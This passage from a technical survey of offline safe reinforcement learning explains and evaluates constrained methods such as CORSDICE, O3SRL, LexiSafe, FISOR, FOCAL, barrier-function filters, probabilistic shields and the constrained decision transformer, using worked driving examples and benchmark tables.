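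As the earlier side-road example showed, the weights then become ratios of action probabilities and no longer give a valid cost estimate. CORSDICE corrects this. It keeps the action weights w(a | s) for training the policy and finds state weights w(s) by solving a second problem, which requires the reweighted visits to each state to balance. The multiplier then responds to the average of w(s) · w(a | s) · c over the log. In the side-road example, the hazard's state weight is 2, which restores the true cost of 12.

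The second problem applies a convex function to an average over actions and next states, but each logged row contains only one of each. Using one sample in place of the average biases the result. For instance, if a quantity is equally likely to be 1 or −1, the square of its average is 0, but the average of its square is 1. CORSDICE therefore trains an extra network to predict the average, and Kim and colleagues prove that this leaves the solution unchanged.

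They report state-of-the-art results on DSRL. The correction removes a systematic error, but it can only reweight states that are in the log.

### What the theory requires of the log

Guarantees for multiplier methods usually rest on two kinds of assumption, one about the data's coverage and one about the critic. *Concentrability* bounds the visit ratio d^π / d^D, so that no policy under consideration spends much of its time where the dataset has few samples. *Realizability* means that the critic can represent the true value function. *Bellman completeness*, which Le and colleagues assume, means that applying a backup to any function the critic can represent gives another function it can represent. A larger network never hurts realizability, but it can break completeness because the backup of every added function must also be representable.

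Hong, Li and Tewari (2023) remove the completeness assumption in *A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Their critics estimate the Lagrangian L, a no-regret method improves the policy against that estimate, and the algorithm chooses the multiplier λ greedily. Since L is linear in λ, the greedy choice is always zero or the largest allowed value. They prove that the resulting policy is nearly optimal for the constrained problem under concentrability and realizability alone. This is an improvement for anyone using neural networks, but the method still needs coverage.

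When the log has only partial coverage, one option is to evaluate each policy with the most pessimistic critic that still fits the log. For example, the critics that fit might all estimate the cost of braking at about 3, while their estimates for a swerve that is absent from the log range from 2 to 30. Using the estimate of 30 keeps the policy to familiar actions, so the log only has to cover one good safe policy. The learned policy can then compete with the safe policies that the log covers, but those may be far from the best that exist. The weighted actor-critic of Wei and colleagues (2024) is one of these adversarial methods.

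A multiplier makes partial coverage harder to achieve. When λ is near zero, the policy player has to find the best policy for reward alone, which may be reckless. A log of only careful driving doesn't cover a reckless policy, so a guarantee that assumes near-optimal play at every λ becomes weak. This is another theoretical reason to keep unsafe episodes in the dataset.

### Choosing the multiplier by trial

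*Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* adapts the game of Le and colleagues to require less computation. Their version runs an offline learner twice and an evaluation four times in every round. The paper's method, O3SRL, limits λ to a few values between 0 and a cap and treats the choice as a *multi-armed bandit*, the problem of repeatedly choosing among options whose payoffs are unknown. Every ten gradient steps, the algorithm draws a value of λ and continues training the policy with the modified reward r − λ · (c − (1 − γ) · l).

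EXP3, a bandit algorithm, then adjusts the probability of the value it drew. Suppose λ can be 0 or 5 with equal probability, the draw is 5, and the policy has a reward of 8. If the policy's cost is 12 against a limit of 10, L is 8 − 5 × 2 = −2. With a step size of 0.1, the probability of drawing 5 rises to about 60%. If the cost is instead 8, L is 18, and the probability drops to about 3%.

The paper proves that the error of the averaged solution is the offline learner's own error plus terms of order √(K/T) and 1/K, for K values of λ and T rounds. If K grows as the cube root of T, the extra error shrinks as T^(−1/3), compared with T^(−1/2) for a continuous multiplier. O3SRL is meant to avoid off-policy evaluation, but the proof assumes that the learner supplies an unbiased estimate of its policy's value, and getting one from a fixed log is off-policy evaluation. The implementation also returns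 the last policy instead of the average. The theorem doesn't cover that policy, which could exceed the cost limit even when the average meets it.

With five values of λ and a cost limit of 5, O3SRL was the only one of nine methods to stay within the limit on all eight tasks, and it had the highest reward of any safe method on two. Its highest normalised cost was 0.68, but the standard deviation across three training runs on that task was 1.18, so some runs probably exceeded the limit. O3SRL also stayed within a limit of 10 on six of seven further tasks.

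The cap on λ affects both cost and reward, although any positive cap is equivalent in the paper's derivation. Lowering the cap from 5 to 2 raised the normalised cost on the drone-circling task from 0.23 to 13.3. Raising it to 10 removed the cost but reduced reward from 0.49 to 0.37. The log contains no information about which cap is right.

On the same task, the researchers also trained with each of the five values held fixed. At the limit of 5, the third value gave a normalised cost of 2.47, while the fourth gave zero cost and a reward of 0.47, close to O3SRL's 0.49. At a limit of 40, the best safe fixed value gave a reward of 0.52, compared with 0.65 for O3SRL. The adaptive choice therefore gains little over a well-chosen constant when the limit is tight. Its main benefit is that nobody has to run unsafe policies to find the constant.

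### LexiSafe: safety before reward

*LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts the two objectives in strict order, first training the policy to minimise cost and then training the same network to increase reward. Both phases build on implicit Q-learning, which trains its critics only on logged actions and so never evaluates unfamiliar ones. The policy then imitates logged actions, weighting each by its *advantage*, which is how far the action's value lies above the estimated value of its state.

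With advantages A_r for reward and A_c for cost, the cost phase weights an action by exp(−A_c) and the reward phase by exp(A_r − λ · A_c), leaving out scaling constants. For example, the cost phase gives a risky action with A_r = 1 and A_c = 2 a weight of 0.14, and a careful action with A_r = 0 and A_c = −1 a weight of 2.7. With λ = 0, the reward phase would favor the risky action, with a weight of 2.7 against 1 for the careful one. With λ = 0.5, it favors the careful action, with a weight of 1.6 against 1. Training in two phases therefore still relies on a multiplier to stop the reward phase from undoing the cost phase. In the published single-cost algorithm, the phases also alternate at every gradient step, so safety training doesn't finish before reward training starts.

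The multiplier update also has a problem, because Yang and colleagues propose to estimate the cost from a random batch of the log. That batch reflects what the behaviour policy did, so the estimate doesn't change when the learned policy does. λ therefore keeps rising if the logged behaviour exceeds the cost limit and falls to zero if it doesn't.

The LexiSafe paper tests its method on 12 DSRL tasks with five training runs each. The averages below are over all 12 tasks. LSPC-O is a variant of LSPC that uses separate models for safety and reward.

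| Method | Tasks within the limit | Average reward | Average normalised cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-Safe | 9 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| COptiDICE | 4 | 0.52 | 2.45 |
| CPQ | 7 | 0.16 | 0.93 |
| FISOR | 12 | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| LSPC-O | 12 | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| LexiSafe | 12 | 0.69 | 0.56 |

LexiSafe earned the most reward, but only slightly more than LSPC-O, and its cost was nearly three times as high. The higher cost is acceptable if staying within the limit is the only requirement, but it leaves less room for error if conditions change after deployment.

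A second version ranks several costs. In a MetaDrive driving task, Yang and colleagues ranked crashes above speeding and then reversed the order. In both cases, the policy met the higher-ranked limit first during training, then the other limit, and then increased its reward. Ordinary implicit Q-learning with a fixed weight on each cost failed to satisfy the constraints, even when the weight on crashes was 5,000 times the weight on speeding.

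The accompanying theory gives weaker guarantees than it seems to. The required number of rows grows with T⁴/ε² times the network size and a coverage constant, where T = 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, T⁴/ε² alone is 100 million. The safety bound applies to the policy from the cost phase, while the reward bound applies to the policy from the reward phase. The system deploys the reward-phase policy, and neither theorem limits its cost.

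## Methods that identify states where violation can still be avoided

Multiplier methods and CPQ both compare an estimated total cost with a limit. In a state where every available action's estimated cost exceeds the limit, that comparison gives little guidance, and CPQ's filter leaves the policy with no training signal. The methods below first estimate whether a state is feasible, meaning that some policy could still avoid a violation from it. Some then train the policy differently in feasible and infeasible states, and others use the estimate to block dangerous actions.

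### A car that can no longer stop

Suppose a car approaches a stationary lorry at 15 metres per second, and full braking reduces its speed by 5 metres per second every second. The car travels 12.5, 7.5 and 2.5 metres in the three seconds it takes to stop, or 22.5 metres in total. If the gap is 20 metres, the car hasn't hit anything yet and the logged cost is 0, but a collision is already certain. If the gap is 35 metres, the car can still stop 12.5 metres short of the lorry.

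To express this in numbers, let h(s) be a function that is positive when state s violates the constraint and zero or negative otherwise. Here h is minus the gap in metres, so a positive value is the distance by which the car overshoots the lorry's bumper. The *feasible value function* is the worst future violation under the best available policy:

V_h(s) = min over policies π of [ max over steps t of h(s_t) ],  starting from s

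Its counterpart Q_h(s, a) fixes the first action as a and assumes the safest behaviour afterwards. A state is feasible if V_h is at most 0. From 20 metres, full braking gives h values of −20, −7.5, 0 and 2.5 at one-second intervals, so V_h = 2.5 and the state is infeasible. From 35 metres, V_h = −12.5, so the state is feasible. Holding speed there for one second would bring the car to the 20-metre state, so Q_h is 2.5 for holding speed and −12.5 for braking. Of these two actions, only braking keeps the car in a feasible state.

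The backup comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a part of control theory that computes which states a system can keep out of danger from:

Q_h(s, a) = max{ h(s), V_h(s′) },  with V_h(s′) = min over a′ of Q_h(s′, a′)

This backup passes the worst value back to earlier states, whereas an ordinary cost backup sums the costs. In the example, the final overshoot of 2.5 reaches every earlier state unchanged because it is larger than h in each of them.

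Unfortunately, this backup also has false solutions. If V_h is 100 everywhere, then max{h, 100} = 100 and every equation holds, although every state now counts as infeasible. A discounted version removes the problem:

Q_h(s, a) = (1 − γ) · h(s) + γ · max{ h(s), V_h(s′) }

With γ = 0.99 and h = −20, the false value of 100 falls to 98.8 after one update and keeps falling. The solution approaches the true function as γ approaches 1.

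A cost critic could in principle identify the same states, but it hardly ever outputs exactly zero, even when no violation lies ahead. V_h has true values on both sides of zero, so a slightly wrong estimate can still classify a state correctly. When Zheng and colleagues replaced V_h with a cost critic in their method, FISOR, average reward on eight simulated robot tasks fell from 0.39 to −0.03 and average normalised cost rose from 0.10 to 1.12.

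### Learning the function from logged actions

The minimum over a′ in the backup includes actions that aren't in the dataset, and taking it would select those whose danger the critic underestimates. FISOR avoids this by using *expectile regression*, which approximates the minimum using only actions in the dataset.

Ordinary regression minimises squared error and so produces a mean. An expectile comes from weighting errors on one side more heavily. FISOR fits V_h(s) to the values Q_h(s, a) of the logged actions by minimising

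|τ − 1(Q_h > V_h)| · (Q_h − V_h)²

With τ = 0.9, actions safer than the current estimate get a weight of 0.9 and more dangerous ones get 0.1. If half the logged drivers braked at 35 metres (a value of −12.5) and half held their speed (2.5), the mean is −5, but the expectile is −11, much closer to the true minimum. If only one driver in 100 braked, the expectile is 1.25 and the state counts as infeasible, even though the log includes a driver who avoided the violation by braking.

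The benchmark logs make this harder because they record only a cost, not a distance. Zheng and colleagues therefore set h to −1 for states with zero cost and to 25 for all others. They chose 25 because FISOR worked best when the average predicted V_h was near zero, and checking that average requires no interaction with the environment.

With these numbers, the method is more cautious than its definition suggests. If holding speed soon leads to a crash (Q_h ≈ 25), braking avoids it (Q_h = −1), and the logged drivers split evenly between the two, the expectile is 1.6, which makes the state infeasible. About 74% of the drivers would have to brake for the state to count as feasible. In a random environment, however, FISOR's estimate of feasibility still allows some risk. The critic averages over outcomes, so an action with a probability p of an unavoidable crash has a Q_h of about 26p − 1 and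 counts as safe if p is below about 4%. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the method can have difficulty with disturbances and probabilistic constraints.

### Reward where safety is possible, recovery elsewhere

FISOR pursues a different objective in each kind of state. In feasible states, it maximises reward over the actions with Q_h at or below 0. In infeasible states, where some violation will happen anyway, it ignores reward and minimises the violation. At 20 metres, for example, braking leads to an overshoot of 2.5 metres and holding speed for another second leads to 17.5, so the objective favours braking. The policy thus learns recovery behaviour offline, as part of the same network that performs the task. (A later section covers methods that switch to a separate recovery policy at run time.)

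The best policy under these objectives, if it must also stay close to the log, is the behaviour policy multiplied by a weight:

w(s, a) = exp(α₁ · A_r) if V_h ≤ 0 and Q_h ≤ 0

w(s, a) = 0 if V_h ≤ 0 and Q_h > 0

w(s, a) = exp(−α₂ · A_h) if V_h > 0

A_r and A_h are the advantages for reward and violation, and α₁ = 3 and α₂ = 5 control how strongly the policy departs from the logged data. FISOR learns the reward values with implicit Q-learning, which uses an expectile that favours high values instead of low ones.

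These weights also limit the damage when FISOR wrongly labels a state infeasible. In the state with an even split of drivers, the infeasible formula gives braking the maximum weight of 150 and holding speed a weight of practically zero, so the policy still brakes. However, it can no longer use reward to choose among several safe actions. The positive V_h also passes back to earlier states, where the same loss can occur.

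FISOR imitates the log with these weights by training a diffusion model to predict the noise added to each logged action. In theory, multiplying each action's squared prediction error by w(s, a) is enough to make the model generate actions from exactly the weighted policy. A diffusion model can represent several separate options, whereas a policy that outputs a single bell curve may average them, for example by driving straight at an obstacle when half the logged drivers swerve left around it and half swerve right.

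When FISOR's policy runs, it generates 16 candidate actions and takes the one with the lowest Q_h. This again favors actions whose Q_h is underestimated, but FISOR reduces the risk by training two critics for Q_h and using the higher estimate.

The feasibility values, reward values and policy are trained separately. Neither set of values depends on the policy, so the policy can't cause errors in them that then make the policy worse. There is also no Lagrange multiplier to tune.

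### How FISOR performed

Zheng and colleagues evaluated FISOR on 26 DSRL tasks, with a cost limit of 10 on the nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks and 5 on the other 17. Each pair in the table gives reward, then normalised cost, both averaged over three training runs with 20 test episodes each.

| Method | Tasks within the limit | Safety-Gymnasium | Bullet-Safety-Gym | MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ-Lag | 0 | 0.38 / 11.38 | 0.71 / 10.63 | 0.59 / 7.48 |
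| COptiDICE | 2 | 0.29 / 5.94 | 0.55 / 7.64 | 0.63 / 10.26 |
| CPQ | 13 | 0.02 / 10.58 | 0.32 / 5.28 | −0.06 / 0.24 |
| FISOR | 26 | 0.30 / 0.35 | 0.39 / 0.10 | 0.36 / 0.25 |

FISOR was the only method in the comparison to stay within the limit on every task, using the same settings throughout. However, it earned almost no reward on some tasks, such as 0.01 on one where a car must press buttons and −0.04 on one with a swimming robot. CPQ was safe on all nine driving tasks but earned less reward there than the worst drive in the log.

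FISOR aims for zero violations but achieved a measured cost of zero on only seven tasks. On one pushing task, its normalised cost of 0.89 amounts to 8.9 units of cost per episode. The cost limits were used only to score the results, not to train FISOR, so it would have failed some of the tasks it passed if the limit had been stricter.

Two further experiments on six Safety-Gymnasium tasks tested individual parts of the method. Removing the objective for infeasible states raised average normalised cost from 0.53 to 4.09 and put five of the six tasks over the limit. This is strong evidence that the policy enters states FISOR considers infeasible, and that learning what to do there reduces cost. Replacing the diffusion model with a Gaussian policy raised average cost to 2.27, again with five tasks over the limit.

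Separating the three parts of training seems to matter at least as much as the choice of value function. Zheng and colleagues also adapted an online reachability method that trains its critics, policy and multiplier together. They added a term to keep the policy close to the logged data, but the method's average cost on the Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks was 17.13, with a reward of −0.08.

### A filter for another controller

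FISOR learns a complete policy. An engineer who already has a working controller might prefer to keep it and correct only its dangerous actions. *V-OCBF* (Tayal, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) uses logged data to learn a filter that makes these corrections.

The filter uses a *control barrier function* B, which is zero or positive in safe states and negative elsewhere. It lets B fall only slowly, and more slowly the closer the system is to the boundary:

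dB/dt + κ(B) ≥ 0

Here κ is an increasing function with κ(0) = 0. At each moment, the filter takes the controller's proposed action and finds the nearest action that satisfies this condition.

For the car, B can be −V_h, the distance that would remain after full braking. If v is speed and u is acceleration, then B = gap − v²/10 and dB/dt = −v − (v/5) · u. If κ(B) = B and the speed is 15, the condition becomes u ≤ (B − 15)/3. The table shows what happens when the controller would otherwise hold the car's speed constant.

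| Gap | B | Highest acceleration allowed | Effect of the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 27.5 | 4.2 | none |
| 35 m | 12.5 | −0.8 | gentle braking |
| 22.5 m | 0 | −5 | full braking |
| 20 m | −2.5 | −5.8 | no solution, as the brakes are too weak |

Engineers traditionally design B by hand from a model of the system. Tayal and colleagues learn it with FISOR's discounted reachability backup, with the signs reversed. Like FISOR, they use expectile regression, but they fit a single network directly to the outcomes of logged steps, whereas FISOR first averages the outcomes of each action and then applies the expectile across actions.

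This difference matters when outcomes depend partly on chance. Suppose every logged driver braked on an icy road, and one in ten ended in a state with B = 12.5 while the rest ended in one with B = −2.5. The average is −1, which is unsafe, but an expectile with τ = 0.9 taken over the outcomes is 5, which looks safe. *V-OCBF* notes that lucky outcomes can mislead the learner and uses an expectile instead of a plain maximum for that reason, but this only reduces the problem.

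The filter also has to predict how an action will change B, so it needs a model of the system's motion. The researchers train this model on the log and use it only when the filter runs. Using it to train B as well would require predictions for actions that the log doesn't cover.

They tested the filter on a simulated ground vehicle that has to avoid an obstacle, running 500 episodes for each of five random seeds. The underlying controller was trained with plain behaviour cloning.

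| Method | Safe episodes | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning alone | 48.9% | 20.5 |
| FISOR | 95.8% | 52.3 |
| Behaviour cloning with the filter | 98.3% | 54.9 |
| The same, with the true model of motion | 99.5% | 55.9 |
| Filter trained through the learned model | 94.6% | 46.4 |

A controller that had failed half the time thus became safer than FISOR. The result in the last row supports keeping the learned model out of training. The filter also had the fewest violations of the methods compared on five velocity-limited robot tasks.

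In continuous time, a correct barrier and an exact model would guarantee safety from any safe starting state if the actuators are strong enough. Tayal and colleagues prove a one-step version of this for their method under ideal conditions. They acknowledge that the learned barrier is not a verified certificate and that they didn't train it to withstand worst-case disturbances. A new controller can also take the system to states the log never covered, where both the barrier and the model are guesses.

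### Latent feasibility guidance

*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* keeps FISOR's feasibility critic but changes how the policy learns from it. The paper's method, FOCAL, addresses a weakness of FISOR's exponential weights. With α₁ = 3, overestimating an action's advantage by 1 multiplies its weight by about 20, so a few such errors can dominate training. If the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the variance of an update divided by its squared mean is exp(9σ²) − 1, which is about 8.5 for σ = 0.5 and about 8,100 for σ = 1. FISOR caps its weights, which prevents such extremes but also gives the same weight to all actions that reach the cap.

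FOCAL instead trains a conditional variational autoencoder, the type of model CPQ uses to detect unfamiliar actions, as its policy. For a logged action a, the model produces a reconstruction â and minimises

‖a − â‖² − λ_r · Q_r(s, â) in feasible states

‖a − â‖² + λ_h · Q_h(s, â) in infeasible states

Each row of the log therefore trains the policy towards a target slightly beyond the logged action, in the direction of either more reward or less danger. The constants λ_r and λ_h control the size of this shift and are not Lagrange multipliers. If the logged acceleration is −1, λ_r is 0.5 and the estimated reward rises by 2 per unit of acceleration, the target becomes −1 + 0.25 × 2 = −0.5. The paper proves that the variance of this update grows at most in proportion to the variance of the critic's error, so doubling σ at most quadruples the bound.

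The extra step relies on the critic's estimates for actions near the logged ones, which FISOR's weighted imitation never needs. In feasible states, the step also doesn't account for danger, so the target can end up slightly on the unsafe side of the boundary. The paper gives a bound on how far over the boundary it can be.

FOCAL discards rows where the state is classified as infeasible but the action as safe, because a true minimum over actions can't be higher than the value of any one action. An expectile, however, can be higher. In the earlier example with an even split of drivers, V_h is 1.6 and Q_h for braking is −1, so with FISOR's settings FOCAL would discard the rows that show braking avoids the violation.

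FOCAL's "latent guidance" applies when the policy runs. The model turns a random code into an action, and codes near the centre tend to give common actions. FOCAL sets the spread of the codes to −V_h, clipped to between 0.1 and 1. The spread is therefore 1 at V_h = −1, 0.4 at V_h = −0.4, and 0.1 in infeasible states. A spread of 1 allows the full variety of actions. From 16 candidate actions, FOCAL picks the one with the highest estimated reward among those with Q_h at or below 0. If there are none, it picks the one with the lowest Q_h. FISOR always picks the candidate with the lowest Q_h, which probably lowers its reward in states where many actions are safe.

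FOCAL and FISOR both stayed within the cost limit on all 26 tasks in FOCAL's evaluation, which replaced two pushing tasks from FISOR's evaluation with two velocity tasks. On Safety-Gymnasium, FOCAL's average reward was 0.47 against FISOR's 0.33, and both had an average cost of 0.39. On Bullet-Safety-Gym, FOCAL had a higher reward (0.54 against 0.39) but also a higher cost (0.17 against 0.10). On MetaDrive, their rewards were about equal, but FOCAL's cost was 0.70 against FISOR's 0.25. FOCAL met the limit only narrowly on three tasks, where its normalised cost was above 0.9.

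FOCAL's clearest improvement over FISOR is speed. A thousand steps of a walking task took 1.43 seconds with FOCAL and about 18 seconds with FISOR, because FISOR's diffusion model needs several passes to produce each action. This difference matters for a robot that must choose an action every few milliseconds.

### Shields built from transition counts

FISOR, FOCAL and the barrier filter all rely on a neural network's estimate of feasibility, with no stated probability that the estimate is correct. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) provides such a probability for problems with a finite number of states. It uses a *shield*, which restricts a policy to actions that pass a safety test computed from counts in the log.

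Someone must first label the unsafe states and the target states, and must specify which transitions are possible at all. The log then only has to supply the probabilities. If an action occurred N times in a state, the observed frequency of each outcome is within

η = √( ln(2/δ_T) / (2N) )

of its true probability, except with a small probability δ_T. Dividing an overall error probability of 0.1 among all transitions makes every interval correct at once with a probability of at least 90%.

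Frozen Lake, one of the test problems, is a grid of 64 squares with holes. If each of its four actions has three possible outcomes, there are 768 transitions and δ_T is about 0.00013. The margin η is then about 0.22 for 100 observations and 0.07 for 1,000.

The shield uses the worst-case probabilities within these intervals to compute the chance of reaching a target without first entering an unsafe state. Suppose an action led to a hole in 5% of attempts and to the target in the rest, and the threshold allows a 20% chance of failure. After 100 attempts, the worst-case chance of failure is 27%, so the shield blocks the action. After 1,000 attempts with the same failure rate, the worst case falls to 12% and the shield allows the action.

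Galesloot and colleagues combine the shield with *safe policy improvement*, which looks for a policy that is very likely to perform at least about as well as the old policy that produced the log. A common version copies the old policy wherever an action has too few observations, but this is safe only if the old policy was safe. The shielded version first removes forbidden actions from the old policy and divides their probability equally among the remaining actions. For example, if the old policy chose three actions with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% and the shield forbids the third, the other two get probabilities of 60% and 40%.

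The threshold applies to risk from the current state onwards and excludes risks already taken. An action with a 10% chance of a fall passes a 20% threshold if a safe route exists afterwards, but a policy that takes ten such actions in a row has a 65% chance of falling. The guarantee therefore covers each choice separately, assuming the safest possible behaviour afterwards, and doesn't limit the risk of a whole episode to 20%.

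The experiments covered four problems with between 26 and 118,000 states, and each experiment was run 1,000 times. Shielding helped most with small logs, especially in the worst 1% of runs. On the largest problem, a maze with moving ghosts, the average of the worst shielded runs was better than the average of all unshielded runs at every log size. On Frozen Lake with little data, the shielded policies avoided the holes but also never reached the goal. With large logs, shielded and unshielded methods performed about equally.

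The approach suits small discrete problems because it needs many visits to the same state. In a log like MetaDrive's, where states rarely repeat, the formula gives a margin above 1, so the interval includes every probability and the data give the shield no information. Even in small problems, wide intervals can leave a state with no action that passes. The implementation then allows the actions that come closest to passing, and the guarantee no longer applies in that state.

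### When the log lacks the escaping action

A state can count as feasible only if the log contains an action that avoids a violation from there, or if a model correctly predicts one. Suppose every logged driver at 35 metres held their speed and later crashed. Expectile regression then gives V_h = 2.5, and the state counts as infeasible even though braking would have prevented the crash. FISOR can't learn to brake there by imitation because it only reweights logged actions, and none of them is braking. It instead learns the least harmful action the drivers took.

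Rare escapes cause a milder form of the same problem, as the expectile for one driver in 100 showed. FOCAL's narrow sampling may make this worse because it concentrates on common actions in infeasible states. In ablations across four tasks, however, the adaptive spread kept cost within the limit and earned at least as much reward as any fixed spread that also did so. The logs for these tasks contained many different behaviours, so the results provide little evidence about states where almost nobody escaped.

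Classifying a state as feasible when violation can no longer be avoided is more dangerous than the opposite error. A neural network may do this because braking worked in states that look similar. If the log records speed and distance but not whether the road is wet, a wet road where the car needs 45 metres to stop looks the same as a dry one. Danger can also go undetected when the dataset lacks violations, so PROCO simulates violations.

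Zheng and colleagues attribute FISOR's remaining violations partly to coverage. FISOR checks Q_h only in logged states, so its safety argument holds only if the policy visits no state far more often than that state appears in the log. One unusual manoeuvre can break that condition, after which the policy relies on a feasibility estimate that has not been tested against any logged action.

A count-based shield handles missing data more cautiously. It gives an action with no observations the widest possible intervals and forbids the action if any possible outcome could lead to too much risk. This prevents most false claims of safety, but it also forbids untried actions that would have avoided a violation. If nobody braked in a fixed log, neither approach can learn from it that hard braking would have worked.

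## Policies that take the cost limit as an input

Most of the methods so far also fix the cost limit before training, which is inconvenient if the limit changes after deployment. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Real-Time Budget Constraints* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples. A system that places adverts has to make good decisions under the different budgets that advertisers set. A self-driving car may need a lower speed or a longer following distance when road conditions change, with no time to retrain its policy.

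### Why a new limit means retraining

Training tunes a Lagrange multiplier to one cost limit. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) warn in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* that changing the limit during training can make the multiplier unstable and cause training to diverge. CPQ also needs retraining when the limit changes.

One workaround is to train a separate policy for each of several limits. Lin and colleagues point out that the spacing is hard to choose. Covering limits from 0 to 80 in steps of 5 takes 17 training runs, and a user who wants a limit of 9 has to use the policy for 5 and lose some reward. Smaller steps would reduce that loss but require more runs.

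### Remaining reward and remaining cost

The constrained decision transformer (CDT) of Liu and colleagues trains one policy for all limits. It uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, to predict the next action in a sequence. For each of the last few steps, the network receives the state, the action taken, and two further numbers, or *tokens*:

R_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + … + r_T  (remaining reward)

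C_t = c_t + c_{t+1} + … + c_T  (remaining cost)

During training, both numbers come from the log, which records how each episode turned out. The network learns by imitation, without a critic or a multiplier. It outputs a normal distribution over actions, and training makes the logged action more likely under that distribution. A small extra term keeps the distribution from becoming too narrow.

To run the policy, a user supplies the first two tokens, such as a reward of 80 and a cost of 10. If the first step earns a reward of 2 at a cost of 1, the tokens become 78 and 9. The policy can therefore respond to cost it has already incurred, which CPQ's filter does not use. However, the system must measure reward and cost at every step after deployment, which Liu and colleagues list as a limitation. If an episode exceeds its cost limit, the remaining cost becomes negative, a value that never occurs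 in the training data.

Adding a cost token to an ordinary decision transformer is not enough to keep its cost within the limit. On five simulated robot tasks with a limit of 10, a policy trained this way had an average normalised cost of 4.42, where any value above 1 exceeds the limit.

### Relabelling impossible requests

Users can ask for combinations that no policy can achieve. Suppose the log contains three episodes.

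| Episode | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| X | 70 | 8 |
| Y | 90 | 25 |
| Z | 50 | 2 |

If a user asks for a reward of 100 at a cost of 10, the network might imitate Y to get close to the reward or X to respect the cost. Its training so far does not determine which it will imitate.

When no logged episode earns the requested reward within the requested cost, CDT adds a relabelled episode to the log. It copies the episode with the highest reward among those within the requested cost, keeping the states and actions but raising the remaining reward and cost at every step to match the request. For example, if the request is a reward of 100 and a cost of 10, and the best such episode is X, with a reward of 70 and a cost of 8, every remaining reward in the copy goes up by 30 and every remaining cost by 2.

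| Point in episode X | Logged reward and cost remaining | Relabelled reward and cost remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 70 and 8 | 100 and 10 |
| Halfway | 40 and 3 | 70 and 5 |
| End | 0 and 0 | 30 and 2 |

The network learns to respond to this request by imitating X. If it succeeds, it earns 30 less reward than requested and incurs 2 less cost, so its tokens match those of the relabelled copy at every step. The algorithm creates many such copies from random requests, each for more reward than any logged episode earned at that cost. The network therefore learns to fall short of the requested reward rather than exceed the requested cost when it cannot meet both.

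Leaving out the relabelling raised the average normalised cost from 0.72 to 1.54 and put all five tasks over the limit. The researchers also held the requested cost fixed and kept raising the requested reward. The policy stayed within the limit with relabelling, but without it the cost kept rising until it exceeded the limit.

However, relabelling treats a request as impossible if no single logged episode achieved it. In the earlier stitching example, joining two episodes achieves a reward of 9 at zero cost, but CDT would match a request for that result to episode B, which has a reward of 5.

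Liu and colleagues also varied the requested cost after training. The actual cost rose with the request but stayed below it, and levelled off once the request exceeded the highest cost in the log. Beyond that point, a simpler imitation policy that received the limit as part of the state did worse: its cost rose sharply on one task and its reward fell on the others. This is good evidence that CDT can interpolate between logged costs. Extrapolating to higher costs is easier to do safely, though, because a looser limit is harder to break. Very tight limits are a more demanding test, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that zero violations remain difficult.

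### Requested cost and actual cost

CDT learns which actions preceded a given outcome in the log. If that outcome was partly due to luck, the same actions may lead to a different one next time.

Suppose a dataset contains 100 drives that take a shortcut and 100 that take a detour. Each shortcut drive earns a reward of 10, but 80 of them incur no cost and 20 incur a cost of 50. Each detour drive earns a reward of 6 at no cost. If a user asks for a reward of 10 at a cost of 0, only the 80 shortcut drives with no cost match, so CDT learns to take the shortcut. The shortcut's average cost is 10, since one drive in five incurs a cost of 50.

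Liu and colleagues use two remedies for this problem. A filter removes rare episodes with unusually high reward and low cost, and the relabelling draws on several good episodes near the best safe one, so that a single unusual result has less influence. Neither helps in this example, because most of the short-cut drives were lucky and look normal.

A theoretical bound, which Hu and colleagues adapt to cost from earlier work on reward, shows how sensitive this kind of imitation is to chance:

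excess cost ≤ ε · (1/α + 3) · H²

Here ε is the largest probability that a step doesn't have its usual outcome, α is the lowest probability that the behaviour policy achieves the requested total from a starting state, and H is the number of steps. The bound assumes that each step costs either 0 or 1. With H = 1,000, α = 0.1 and ε = 0.000001, it allows an excess of 13. This is a worst case, but in general the bound can't be improved by more than a constant factor.

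CDT does miss its targets in practice. In tests by Hu and colleagues on a task where a simulated car presses buttons, its average cost was about 59 when the limit was 10.

One precaution is to give the policy a target below the real limit. Su, Peng and colleagues (2025) tried this with CDT in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. On one task, lowering the target to 70% of the limit reduced normalised cost from 0.90 to 0.61. On a driving task, it reduced the cost only from 1.92 to 1.85, which is still nearly twice the limit. A user can't tell from the target alone how much lowering it will reduce the cost.

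### Planning whole episodes within a budget

Lin and colleagues' method, TREBI, applies the budget to every episode instead of to the average across episodes, and it plans the whole episode at once. It trains a diffusion model, the type of model OASIS uses to generate data, to produce sequences of states and actions like those in the log.

Let p_β(τ) be the probability of an episode τ under the behaviour policy, with total reward R(τ) and total cost C(τ). The aim is a distribution over episodes with the highest average reward, subject to two conditions: every episode must stay within the budget b, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the log must stay within a tolerance ε. The paper proves that the solution is

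q(τ) ∝ p_β(τ) · exp(α · R(τ))  if C(τ) ≤ b

q(τ) = 0  otherwise

where α depends on ε and b. If episodes X, Y and Z are equally common and α = 0.05, a budget of 10 removes Y and gives X a probability of 73% and Z 27%. With a budget of 30, Y comes back with 67%, while X drops to 24% and Z to 9%. (I.e. α stays the same here to keep the arithmetic simple.) The budget affects only the reweighting, so changing it doesn't require retraining the diffusion model.

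When the policy runs, the gradient of an objective steers each denoising step towards better plans, and the policy takes the first action of the finished plan. Generating the whole plan together avoids the errors that build up when a simulator predicts one step at a time, as PROCO's does. But each decision is slow, as with FISOR's diffusion model.

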